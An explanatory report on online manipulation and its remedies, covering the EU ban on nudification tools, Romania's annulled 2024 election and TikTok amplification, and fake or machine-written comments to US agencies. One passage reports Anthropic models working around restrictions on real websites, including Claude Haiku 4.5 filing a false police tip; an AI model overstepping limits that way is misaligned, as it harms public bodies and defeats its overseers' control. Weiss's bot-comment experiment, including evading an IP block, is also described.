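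These replies are fairly convincing for the American law, provided that platforms use it only for intimate images. They are weaker for India's three-hour rule, which covers government orders against many kinds of unlawful content, including some political speech. A platform has little time to question an order, and the post may be about the government that issued it. An appeal like the one in the DSA would reduce the damage in both countries, as would a penalty for knowingly false complaints. A platform could also hide a reported image at once and give a reviewer until the next day to decide carefully whether to delete it. Random audits of the removals would show how often the complaints were false.

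### The EU ban on nudification tools

The newest remedy is an EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It was added by the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also postponed the AI Act's rules on human oversight. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the ban covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without that person's freely given and specific consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if its system is meant to make such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatably do so and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification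 apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. A person or company that uses a system but does not provide it breaks the law only by using it to make such material.

The provider's part of the ban resembles a risk assessment with a fixed minimum result. After January 2026, any company with an image editor would have difficulty arguing that it could not foresee this use. The ban also fills a gap by covering standalone apps whose output may never appear on a platform.

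The remedies would treat two typical products of the Grok episode differently.

| Remedy | When it applies | A photograph edited to show a woman in a bikini, posted on X | An explicit image that a user makes in an app and never posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA risk duties | Before launch and every year | Covered as a risk, even if the image is lawful | Covered only if the app counts as part of a very large platform or a related system |
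| US 48-hour deadline | After the victim's request | Probably not covered, because it shows no nudity or sexual act | Not covered |
| India's two-hour deadline | After a complaint | Probably covered as an altered image of a real person | Not covered |
| EU ban on tools | While the tool is on the EU market | Probably not covered, because it shows no intimate parts | Covered |

The bikini column matters because CCDH's figure of 3 million included images of people in swimwear. Much of what caused the outcry may therefore fall outside both the American deadline and the European ban. The DSA duties are vaguer and slower to enforce, but they can cover harmful uses that legislators did not think to define.

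Enforcement of the ban has only begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only site that appeared to have gone was subject to Estonian law. Green members of the European Parliament, who want tougher enforcement, commissioned the research, and one day is too short to judge whether the ban works.

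The maximum penalty is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission's AI Office has sole authority over AI systems built into very large platforms. The penalty could deter a company like xAI, but it is less likely to deter anonymous website operators with no assets in Europe. The Commission has therefore asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudification tools from spreading through their services. These companies can cut many users off from a site at once, even when nobody knows who runs it.

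Critics question whether the EU needed a new rule. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the harm is real but argues that legislators rushed the ban and bypassed the AI Act's procedure for adding prohibitions. It also objects that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. Vergnolle asks whether Europe should first enforce the laws it has. Her objection is strong for Grok on X, where the DSA already applied, but much weaker for the nine sites, which are far too small to have the duties of a very large platform.

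## Romania's annulled presidential election

On 6 December 2024, two days before the run-off, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election. Its main reasons were the way one candidate had gained support online and the undeclared money behind his campaign. Annulment is more drastic than a fine or an order to remove content because it discards the votes of millions of people, nearly all of whom did nothing wrong. The judges therefore needed a reliable account of what had happened on TikTok, and they ruled two days after the public first saw the evidence.

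### From the first round to the repeat election

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2024 | Călin Georgescu, a right-wing independent, wins the first round with 22.94%. Elena Lasconi comes second |
| 28 November | The Court orders a recount. The Supreme Council of National Defence discusses intelligence about the campaign |
| 2 December | The Court confirms the results and allows the run-off to go ahead |
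| 4 December | President Klaus Iohannis declassifies the intelligence documents |
| 6 December | The Court annuls the whole election while Romanians abroad are already voting in the run-off |
| 9 March 2025 | The Central Electoral Bureau rejects Georgescu's candidacy for the repeat election |
| 4 and 18 May 2025 | Romania holds the repeat election, and Nicușor Dan wins |

The dates up to the annulment come mainly from the *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) by the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe. The 2025 dates come from Andreescu (2025).

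### How a little-known candidate came first

The Romanian Intelligence Service's declassified *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) reports that Georgescu's support in polls rose from under 1% between 30 October and 5 November to 6.2% on 15–20 November and 10.6% on 20–21 November. The service concluded that a coordinated campaign, mainly on TikTok, had caused the rise. The polls fit that explanation but cannot confirm it, because a candidate whom voters discovered late and liked would have risen in the same way.

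TikTok mostly shows people videos from accounts they do not follow. Its software chooses them partly by how other viewers have reacted, so likes and comments can bring a video a much larger audience. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a study of researchers' access to platform data, describes three ways people seem to have exploited this. Coordinated accounts generated fake engagement and influenced TikTok's search recommendations. Influencers joined at least one undisclosed campaign that described an ideal candidate without naming one. Some people also promoted political content through virtual gifts, which viewers send during livestreams and recipients can exchange for money.

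The effects of these methods are hard to separate. If fake comments push a video into the feeds of 100,000 people and 5,000 of them like it, the likes are genuine, but most would not exist without the fake comments.

### What the declassified documents asserted

The Romanian Intelligence Service described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that was linked to Georgescu's campaign and became very active two weeks before the vote. It also identified a Telegram channel that gave supporters videos to post, hashtags and emoji to use, and instructions for altering copies of the videos so that TikTok would treat them as original. The channel had 1,088 subscribers on election day.

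The service found that the accounts shared no IP addresses and took this as a sign of deliberate concealment. But 25,000 supporters with no connection to one another would also have had separate addresses, so the finding does not show whether the network was fake.

The note also summarises data that TikTok gave the authorities on 28 November, which concerned far fewer accounts. TikTok found 1,183 accounts that used one campaign hashtag in all their videos. It judged that 76 of them existed only to promote Georgescu, and linked the rest to real people who had posted voluntarily. Another 83 accounts left 2,912 comments with a distinctive string of emoji, and Georgescu's official account wrote 23% of those comments.

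The documents also contradicted one another. According to *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024), from the national news agency Agerpres, the Interior Ministry had found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to 24 November. Views rose by hundreds of millions after 25 November, when Georgescu was already famous for winning. Botan (2025) gives more than 700 million views for his hashtag between 7 September and 6 December, but that total probably greatly overstates what people saw before they voted.

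RFE/RL reported that the intelligence service believed Georgescu had Russian backing, but the service's note on TikTok does not make that claim. The note mentions a network affiliated with the Russian outlet Sputnik that targeted users in Romania and Moldova, without connecting it to the 25,000 accounts. The Interior Ministry noticed that some influencers' scripts reused text from a campaign for a pro-Russian candidate in Moldova, which suggests a common source but does not identify it. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) observed that the agencies had not provided concrete evidence.

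The intelligence service's note also left out how many of the accounts were automated, how many voters saw a video because of them, and how many votes this changed. The authorities found no sign that anyone had tampered with the count. Agerpres reports that the state telecommunications service had blocked cyberattacks on the systems it managed and found no sign that voting data had been compromised.

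### Who paid for the promotion

Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing. The intelligence service found that Bogdan Peșchir, a cryptocurrency trader who used the name "bogpr", had given away more than €1 million on TikTok, which Agerpres reported as the cost of Georgescu's campaign there. TikTok confirmed that Peșchir paid a smaller sum, $381,000, to users who promoted Georgescu between 24 October and 24 November. The Bloomberg feature *Did Romania's "King of TikTok" Really Sway a Presidential Election?* (Weinglass, 2026) describes Peșchir as the biggest tipper on Romanian TikTok, so some of this money may have had nothing to do with politics.

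The campaign also included more than 100 influencers, who together had over 8 million active followers. The Interior Ministry found that the usual rate was 400 lei per 20,000 followers, and that most did not know they were promoting a particular candidate. A South African company separately offered influencers €1,000 to share a video.

In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party (PNL) had paid for one of the influencer campaigns. Botan calls this a misuse of taxpayers' money. The PNL had its own candidate, so if the report is right, the party presumably did not mean to help Georgescu. The videos described a good president without naming one, and the Interior Ministry found signs that fake accounts had promoted a candidate in the comments. Someone could therefore have used the comments to redirect a campaign that a rival party had paid for.

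Prosecutors later accused Peșchir of helping to finance a network of more than 20,000 TikTok accounts that posted over 2.1 million comments in support of Georgescu. VSquare, an investigative journalism outlet, reported that, according to leaked documents from the case, the computers controlling the first network were in Turkey and the accounts dated from 2022 and 2023. The prosecutors' version is more specific than the intelligence service's and hard to reconcile with it, because the service emphasised older accounts and found no shared infrastructure. The two versions may describe different networks, and the prosecutors' version is still an accusation.

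TikTok first said there was no evidence of covert influence operations or foreign interference in the presidential election, ITMania reports. It later disclosed six covert networks aimed at Romania, according to InfoRadar (2025), a Romanian defence ministry site. Their fake accounts supported several candidates, Georgescu in particular. The largest network had over 27,000 accounts, and TikTok removed it only in December, after the first round. The disclosure is probably the best evidence of large-scale fake activity, because TikTok has the records and had an interest in denying the problem. But it became public in April 2025, four months after the Court ruled.

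| Type of support | Best evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Automated or fake accounts | TikTok's removal of a network of over 27,000 accounts | How many people saw a video because of them before voting |
| Paid promotion by people | Payments of $381,000 that TikTok confirmed, and unlabelled posts by paid influencers | Who ultimately paid, and how much Georgescu's campaign knew |
| Ordinary support | TikTok's finding that most of the 1,183 hashtag accounts belonged to real volunteers | How many would have joined without the fake and paid promotion |

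### The Court's reasoning

In *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024), known in English as Ruling 32, the nine judges of Romania's Constitutional Court held unanimously that irregularities had affected every stage of the election. They acted on their own initiative, under an article of the constitution that requires the Court to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure.

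The Constitutional Court's judges argued that voters could not form their opinions freely, because one candidate's promoters had evaded electoral law, abused the platforms' algorithms and left campaign material unlabelled. They also found that the candidates had not competed on equal terms, since this candidate's exposure had reduced the others' in direct proportion. They added that his declared budget of zero contradicted the intelligence documents.

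The point about money is the strongest because it rests on comparing the candidate's own declaration with payments that TikTok had confirmed, and doesn't require anyone to count fake accounts. There was also a practical case for acting before the run-off, since the Court might otherwise have had to remove a president-elect. And if no court can act on a serious breach of campaign rules once people have voted, a candidate who expects to win has little reason to obey those rules.

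The Court's reasoning about exposure is weaker. The Court gave no data for its claim that one candidate's greater exposure reduced the other candidates' exposure in direct proportion, and this need not happen, because people can watch more political videos in total. It did not name the candidate, a platform or a foreign state, or estimate how many votes the irregularities had affected. It also referred to the use of artificial intelligence, but the intelligence service's note on TikTok describes no AI-generated campaign material.

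### Objections to the annulment

Brussels Signal's opinion article *Zero evidence* (2025) reviews the documents item by item and points out that the influencers' hashtags did not mention Georgescu, that campaigns everywhere coordinate volunteers in chat groups, and that 797 of the supposed campaign accounts were older than TikTok. *PresidentialElections2024/SRI specifications regarding TikTok network* (Lupășteanu, 2024) reports that the intelligence service had already explained the accounts' age: people outside China could have used the original Chinese app from 2016 through a virtual private network. This shows how such accounts were possible, but not why hundreds of Romanian campaign accounts would have begun that way.

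The article also says the documents don't suggest foreign funding, but this overlooks the South African company's offer. Its broader criticism is still sound. The published notes mostly contain conclusions, which outsiders cannot check without the data.

Georgescu had little chance to contest the evidence. The Court opened the case and decided it on the same day, and its ruling records no hearing and no submissions from the candidates. The decision was final. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a challenge from Georgescu (Brussels Signal, 2025) without examining the merits, because the right to free elections in the European Convention on Human Rights did not cover the Romanian presidency.

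In March 2025, the Central Electoral Bureau barred Georgescu from the repeat election, relying partly on Ruling 32, which the Constitutional Court had issued without a hearing. No court had convicted him of manipulating the first election. According to the Venice Commission, most of its member states do not exclude a candidate from a repeat election merely because the candidate's violations led to the annulment.

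The timing of the annulment made the damage worse. OSW (2024), a Polish research institute, reports that as many as 37,000 people had already voted abroad in the run-off. The Court had confirmed the first-round results only four days earlier. Lasconi and her supporters suspected that the judges wanted to give the Social Democratic Party, which had narrowly missed the run-off, another chance. Nobody has proved this, but such suspicions are harder to answer when a court does not publish detailed evidence.

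### The Venice Commission's guidance

The Venice Commission published its report on 27 January 2025 after a request from the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. It did not judge the Romanian ruling or the facts behind it, but set out general conditions for annulling an election:

- Annulment must be a last resort, and must do less harm than accepting the flawed result.
- The court must clearly establish serious irregularities that may have affected the outcome. It does not have to prove that they did, because that would be too high a hurdle.
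- A court that acts on its own initiative needs a clear legal basis and must explain what evidence convinced it. The affected candidates must be able to respond.
- The decision must specify the violations and the evidence. It cannot rest solely on classified intelligence, which may only provide context.

The report separates what candidates say in an online campaign from how they fund and disclose it. Freedom of expression protects most political messages, even misleading ones, and the experts found it hard to see how the content of messages could justify annulling an election. Breaches of the rules on money and transparency can justify annulment if they are serious enough. Success on social media is not itself a breach, and a judge must not assume that a candidate is responsible for everything supporters post.

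Under these standards, the Court was right to examine the finances, but its ruling looks weak on the candidates' right to respond and on the likely effect on the vote. The Venice Commission lists Romania among the countries that seem to require an effect on the result to be more likely than not, rather than merely possible. The intelligence documents were declassified before the judges used them, but this did little to make the claims verifiable because the underlying data were not public.

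*Venice Commission*, by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, presents the Commission's report as showing that the annulment violated several democratic standards. That is a reasonable inference from the conditions above, but the Commission did not make it.

### The EU case against TikTok

On 5 December 2024 the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data about election risks, according to Romania Insider's *EC opens proceedings against TikTok for election risks after Romanian presidential elections*. On 17 December it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act over TikTok's handling of those risks, which it can investigate without deciding who should have won the election.

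The European Commission's investigation of TikTok was still open almost two years later. Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU’s probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a Commission spokesperson called the company "extremely cooperative". In September the chair of a European Parliament committee urged the Commission to publish its findings, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026). DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that on 8 October the spokesperson said the Commission was still requesting evidence from TikTok and could get more from other European elections. There was still no result in early November, according to Veridica's television programme *Breaking Fake News*.

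Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reports that the unfinished investigation has already led TikTok to improve how it detects and labels political accounts. However, two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the Commission's slowness "a danger to democracy".

Outside researchers have not been able to settle the matter either. DFRLab found that engagement on Telegram and TikTok rose sharply before Georgescu's poll numbers did, but researchers cannot tell from public counts which views and comments came from real people, or why TikTok recommended a video. The intelligence service complained in its note that TikTok's tool for researchers provided less data than they could collect from public pages. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency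 under the Digital Services Act* describes a separate case in which the Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok in October 2025 on researchers' access to data.

### What a court would need, and how quickly

A court first has to decide which outcome might have changed. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the Social Democrat Marcel Ciolacu, who came third, but Lasconi beat Ciolacu to second place by only about 2,700 votes.

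Georgescu would have missed the run-off only if he had finished behind both Lasconi and Ciolacu. Suppose, for illustration, that manipulation put his videos in front of three million voters who would not otherwise have seen them, and that any voters it persuaded would otherwise have stayed at home. It would have had to persuade about 12% of them to account for his place in the run-off. If it reached only 300,000 voters, it could not have done so even by persuading them all. If the persuaded voters would instead have divided evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu, about two thirds as many would have been enough, because each switch also takes a vote from a rival. But a loss of fewer than 3,000 votes by Ciolacu, relative to Lasconi, could have decided who faced Georgescu. The condition that irregularities "may have affected the outcome" is therefore hard to meet for Georgescu's place in the run-off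 but very easy to meet for Lasconi's.

The most useful figure would be how many people in Romania saw the videos before voting because fake engagement had raised the videos' ranking. Only TikTok could estimate this, using records of when accounts were created, what controlled them, and why its software recommended each video. The court would also need payment records from TikTok and the influencer agencies, independent experts to check the company's analysis, and replies from the candidates. It would still have to judge how persuasive the videos were, but it could rule out effects too large for an audience of that size.

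The first round and the planned run-off were 14 days apart. If the platform preserved its records during the campaign, a court might allow three days for it to deliver them, a week for experts to examine them, four days for the candidates to respond and three for the judges to decide. That makes 17 days, so the run-off would have to be postponed by at least a week. This timetable is optimistic, since the European Commission has spent nearly two years on its case, although it is examining more broadly how well TikTok managed its risks. The Venice Commission normally recommends three to five days for filing an election appeal and the same for deciding it, but accepts longer limits for complex disputes about campaigning and money. A court could probably establish an undeclared payment within the 14 days, because that requires far less data.

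Enforcing the rules before the vote would be better still. On 20 November the Central Electoral Bureau ordered the removal of Georgescu's campaign material that lacked the required identification code. The electoral authority sent TikTok the order at 8 a.m. the next day, and TikTok took almost 30 hours to confirm that it had blocked the posts in Romania. Later checks found that Romanians could still see such material on election day. Fully carrying out the order would have removed much of the unlabelled promotion at least a day before the polls opened, without cancelling anyone's vote.

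## Machine-written comments, complaints and tips to public bodies

Election officials check that each voter is a real person who votes only once. Between elections, public bodies ask for people's opinions, usually in writing, but do much less to check who is responding. On many government websites, anyone can type a name, paste in a comment and submit it. Software has long been able to do this millions of times, and language models can now make every comment different.

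Reviewers at public bodies have more time than moderators or stock exchanges do. A federal consultation in the United States generally stays open for about 60 days, and the agency can then take months to decide. Reviewers mostly lack reliable information about how many people are writing to them and whether those people are who they say they are.

### What US agencies must do with comments

Congress often leaves federal agencies to write the detailed rules that put a law into effect. Agencies invite comment because the people a rule affects know things that officials do not. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies, with some exceptions, to announce a proposed rule and let people submit "data, views, or arguments". They must then consider the relevant material, according to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), from the Administrative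 Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The Supreme Court has said that agencies must also respond to significant comments.

*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. One comment with good evidence can oblige an agency to reply when ten thousand copies of a slogan might not. Courts have enforced this duty. They blocked federal approval of changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, in three states because officials had not considered comments saying that the changes would defeat the programme's purpose.

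The number of comments still matters in practice, because a large number attracts press coverage and can give politicians a reason to act. Marcum and Paine calculate that comments on proposed rules published on regulations.gov, the main federal consultation website, rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. A small number of proposals attract a large share of them. At two minutes each, reading 150,000 comments would take about three people working full-time for a year. That is expensive but possible, whereas people could not check every post that a social network removes.

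### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

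| Who submitted the fake comments | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Companies working for a campaign that the broadband industry funded | For repeal | More than 8.5 million |
| A 19-year-old in California | Against repeal | More than 7.7 million |
| A group that investigators could not identify | Against repeal | More than 1.6 million |

The industry campaign spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment. Its internal documents described the aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The companies it hired copied names and addresses they already held and said that the people listed had agreed to take part. One used details stolen in a data breach and posted online. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, so they had not broken New York law. Three of the companies they hired agreed to pay $4.4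 million. She announced this in May 2021, more than three years after the FCC voted 3–2 for repeal.

Researchers had noticed the fakes much sooner because most came from simple templates, in which a program chose among interchangeable phrases such as "I strongly" and "I want to". A sentence with eight such slots and three choices for each has 3⁸, or 6,561, versions, but text analysis can find the structure they share. The text was a poor guide to who was behind the comments, however. One early tally put all the comments in favour of net neutrality at about 5 million, but investigators later found more than 9 million fake ones on that side alone. The investigators needed company records to work out who had sent which comments.

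### Weiss's experiment with machine-written comments

If software wrote every comment afresh, there would be no shared template to detect. Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, tested this in October 2019 on a real consultation about Idaho's plan to add work-reporting requirements to Medicaid.

1. He collected 18,896 comments from 21 earlier consultations on similar plans in 17 states, and replaced the names of places and governors with Idaho ones.
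2. He trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on these comments. It generated 179,034 new ones.
3. He read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.
4. A program submitted these over four days, with random pauses. After 897, the website appeared to block his university's internet address, so the program sent the other 104 through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt.
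5. When the consultation closed, he told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

His comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 the agency received. He then recruited people online to tell them apart from the others. The 108 who passed a qualifying test with obvious examples each judged 20 comments, drawn from a pool of 50 by the program and 50 by other senders. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing. They judged 69% of the machine-written comments and 67% of the others to be human-written. One machine-written comment was presented as coming from "a physician and health educator", and everyone who saw it thought a person had written it.

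Weiss picked the most convincing comments by hand, and his judges, who were not agency staff, spent an average of only 13.5 seconds on each. Officials with more time might have done somewhat better. But he spent less than $100 and used an old laptop and a model that is tiny by present standards. Today's models would hardly need the selection step, so machine-written comments are probably harder to spot now than the experiment suggests.

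### The campaign against a California air-quality rule

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules to discourage new gas heaters. The rules would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district expected them to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition.

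A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, and he did not answer questions about who paid.

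It is unclear whether AI wrote the emails. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive denied it to Canary Media and had earlier said the company reached the total by contacting more than half a million people in its database. A Sierra Club campaigner who supported the rules does not believe the denial.

There is better evidence that some of the emails carried false names. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders, and five replied. Two said they had sent the message, and three said they knew nothing about it. The other 167 emails could all have been genuine or all false, so if the replies are accurate, between 3 and 170 of the 172 people had not sent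 the email. The district reasonably drew no conclusion about the whole batch.

The effect on the vote is just as uncertain. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", though a consultant has a commercial reason to say so. The board was also under other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, almost 40 local governments objected, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting were worried about cost. In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, board members who celebrated the result put the cost of the rules at $7 billion. Two members would have had to change sides for the rules to pass.

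Officials elsewhere have faced the same problem. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people told a newspaper that they had not sent the comments on air-quality rules submitted under their names. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails about a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents named as senders had not written them. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several communities who have received large numbers of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy.

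### The 401(k) comments and the regulations.gov counter

A campaign can mislead an agency without AI. In August 2026 Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a Trump administration proposal on 401(k) plans, which are employer-sponsored retirement accounts. Some carried the names of dead people, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). The comments seemed to follow five templates and gave no personal details, while more than 30,000 opponents supplied details such as a name, a city or an email address.

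Bloomberg tried to reach dozens of the named supporters, and in five cases the person or a relative denied sending the comment. It also asked more than two dozen firms and groups that backed the rule, and none said they knew who had organised the campaign. The five denials don't establish how many of the 12,000 comments were fake, and form letters are legitimate if the people named on them agreed to sign.

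The official count of comments was unreliable too. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov could say how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the website added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad tested this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026).

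| Proposal | Comments received, according to the website | Comments posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | The researchers' own test |
| Federal grant rules | 496,606 | 164,654 | Inflated entries |
| Safety order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Unknown, but probably inflated entries |
| Clean water rule | 121,798 | 2,095 | Mass mailings, which the agency posts as single representative letters |

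Reporters had cited half a million comments on the grant rules as a sign of public interest. The true figure was about a third of that, which was still unusually high. In a random sample of 300 other proposals, most totals were close to the number of comments posted, so the fault had not affected the whole site. But someone who saw only the total could not have distinguished the clean water rule, where the gap was mostly innocent, from the Airbus order.

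The General Services Administration, which runs the website, removed the question on 4 September and reworded the description of the count six days later. Marcum and Haddad established the dates from archived copies of the site's code. The agency did not correct the old totals, so the million false comments from the test were still on display in October.

### Complaints and tips

The same software can write complaints to a regulator, and here many of the senders are genuine. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports that complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles disputes with banks and lenders, had increased fivefold by September 2026. Chen cites research by Chris Schmitz, who attributes the rise to ordinary people finally being able to manage the paperwork, not to fraud. This explanation is plausible, but the size of the effect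 is uncertain because the article gives no totals or starting date, and a rise in complaints does not by itself show how many people used AI.

If it is right, the bureau has a different problem from the FCC's. A person whose bank overcharged her has a valid complaint even if a chatbot wrote it, and the bureau would fail her if it rejected machine-written text. But if complaints increase fivefold and the staff does not grow, a complaint that used to get 50 minutes of attention will get ten. Similar pressure has reached planning offices in Britain, where a service called Objector scans planning applications and drafts objections for neighbours. It has also reached research funders, a dozen of which have seen applications rise by 57% since 2022. A bank's records can usually show whether a complaint is true, but there are no comparable records for checking an opinion about gas heaters.

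In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was one of several unintended actions that Anthropic's models took on real websites, some run by government agencies, during testing or internal use. Anthropic disclosed these actions on 9 October. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

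The tip was marked as spam, so it probably took up little of detectives' time. Fortune reported that the police nevertheless called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had little reason to trace a message that looked like spam, so discovery depended mainly on Anthropic, which could check what its model had done. The company evidently had no alert for tests that reached a real police form. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents models from filing tips during those tests, but doesn't affect agents that customers run.

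### Checking who sent a comment

The most direct remedy is to confirm each sender's identity before accepting a comment. Weiss recommended starting with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software. They would slow an attack, but programs keep getting better at solving them, and some people with disabilities can't use them. He also suggested sending a code to the commenter's phone or email address. A rich campaign could buy thousands of phone numbers, but that would leave a trail for investigators.

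Such a check would exclude people without a phone or email address and put off those who fear retaliation, such as an employee who comments on a rule for her own industry. It would suit a police tip line badly, because witnesses to a murder have even more reason to want anonymity. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the South Coast district is considering human verification for every comment, and quotes planners who worry that fear of data leaks would keep people away. The planners suggest asking only for a postcode, which is easy to give but also easy to fake. Proof of personhood, which would let people show that they are human without giving a name, might avoid some of these problems. Even a perfect identity check would not show whether the sender had read the comment or who paid for the campaign behind it.

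California has chosen to penalise false names instead of requiring identification. Under a law signed on 30 September 2026, AI systems do not count as members of the public in consultations. The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). People may still use AI to take part themselves, as long as they take part about as often as an ordinary person would.

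The protection for personal use is valuable, particularly for disabled people, but the law has gaps. Its ban applies only to AI, so if CiviClick's denial is true, the ban would not have covered the campaign that helped to inspire it. Agencies may use AI companies' detection tools, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) describes these tools as covering images, audio and video, so they would not help with a typed comment. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that officials might have to question people to find out who was human, or could dismiss an awkward request as machine-written. The limit on volume might also affect a journalist who sends the same records request to every city in the state.

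An agency can avoid burdening everyone by contacting a sample of the named senders afterwards. This excludes nobody unless the agency treats silence as proof of fraud, which would penalise people who ignore unexpected emails. The weakness of this method is that few people may reply. If staff had chosen the 172 people in the South Coast sample at random and all had replied, the district could have estimated the share of false names to within about eight percentage points. Only five replied, so it learned almost nothing except that some names were false. Staff would probably learn more by choosing fewer people and pursuing each one by phone and letter.

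### Grouping duplicates and weighing arguments

Grouping identical comments saves reading time without requiring commenters to identify themselves. ACUS recommends software for this, and suggests that organisers collect many signatures on one comment. Grouping would have reduced the 12,000 supportive comments on the 401(k) rule to about five texts. But it doesn't show whether the signatures are real, and a dishonest campaign can defeat it by using a language model to write 12,000 different letters. Those letters would look more like spontaneous opinion than the form letters of an honest campaign.

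Grouping similar comments can also hide differences between them. If someone adds a paragraph about her child's asthma to a form letter, careless grouping will bury it. Free Press, a media advocacy group, warned in 2021 that agencies should not treat mass comments from the public like fraudulent ones. It argued that mass participation matters most for communities of colour, whom harmful policies affect disproportionately.

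Agencies can go further and ignore how many comments they receive, which is close to what the law already expects. The 18 million fake comments on net neutrality would then have counted only for the handful of arguments in them, and neither side would have gained much by sending them. Ignoring volume seems the best basic defence, because it works even when nobody can tell who wrote a comment. It is less useful for bodies like the South Coast board, whose elected members have good reason to care what voters think.

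The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, objects that people's preferences are often relevant to a decision, and that the Act mentions "views" alongside data and arguments. A commenter who has no lawyer and does not want a pipeline near her house may have little to offer beyond that preference. An agency that wants to know how common such views are could survey randomly chosen residents, which would be far more reliable than counting comments.

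Weighing arguments also leaves false evidence unchecked. One of Weiss's machine-written comments was written as if by a social worker with 35 years' experience in Idaho, and described clients who had no transport, phones or internet access. If true, this would be useful evidence about a reporting requirement, but it is worthless if the social worker doesn't exist. An agency can judge a logical argument without knowing its author, but it should verify a personal account before relying on it. Usually, few enough of these accounts matter that staff can telephone the people who submitted them.

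### Using AI to read comments

Agencies can also use AI to sort and summarise what they receive. This would help with surges of genuine submissions, including complaints, and could find the same argument in differently worded letters, which simple grouping cannot. But the software may misread or misfile submissions written in an unusual way or in another language, and it cannot verify that the senders are real people.

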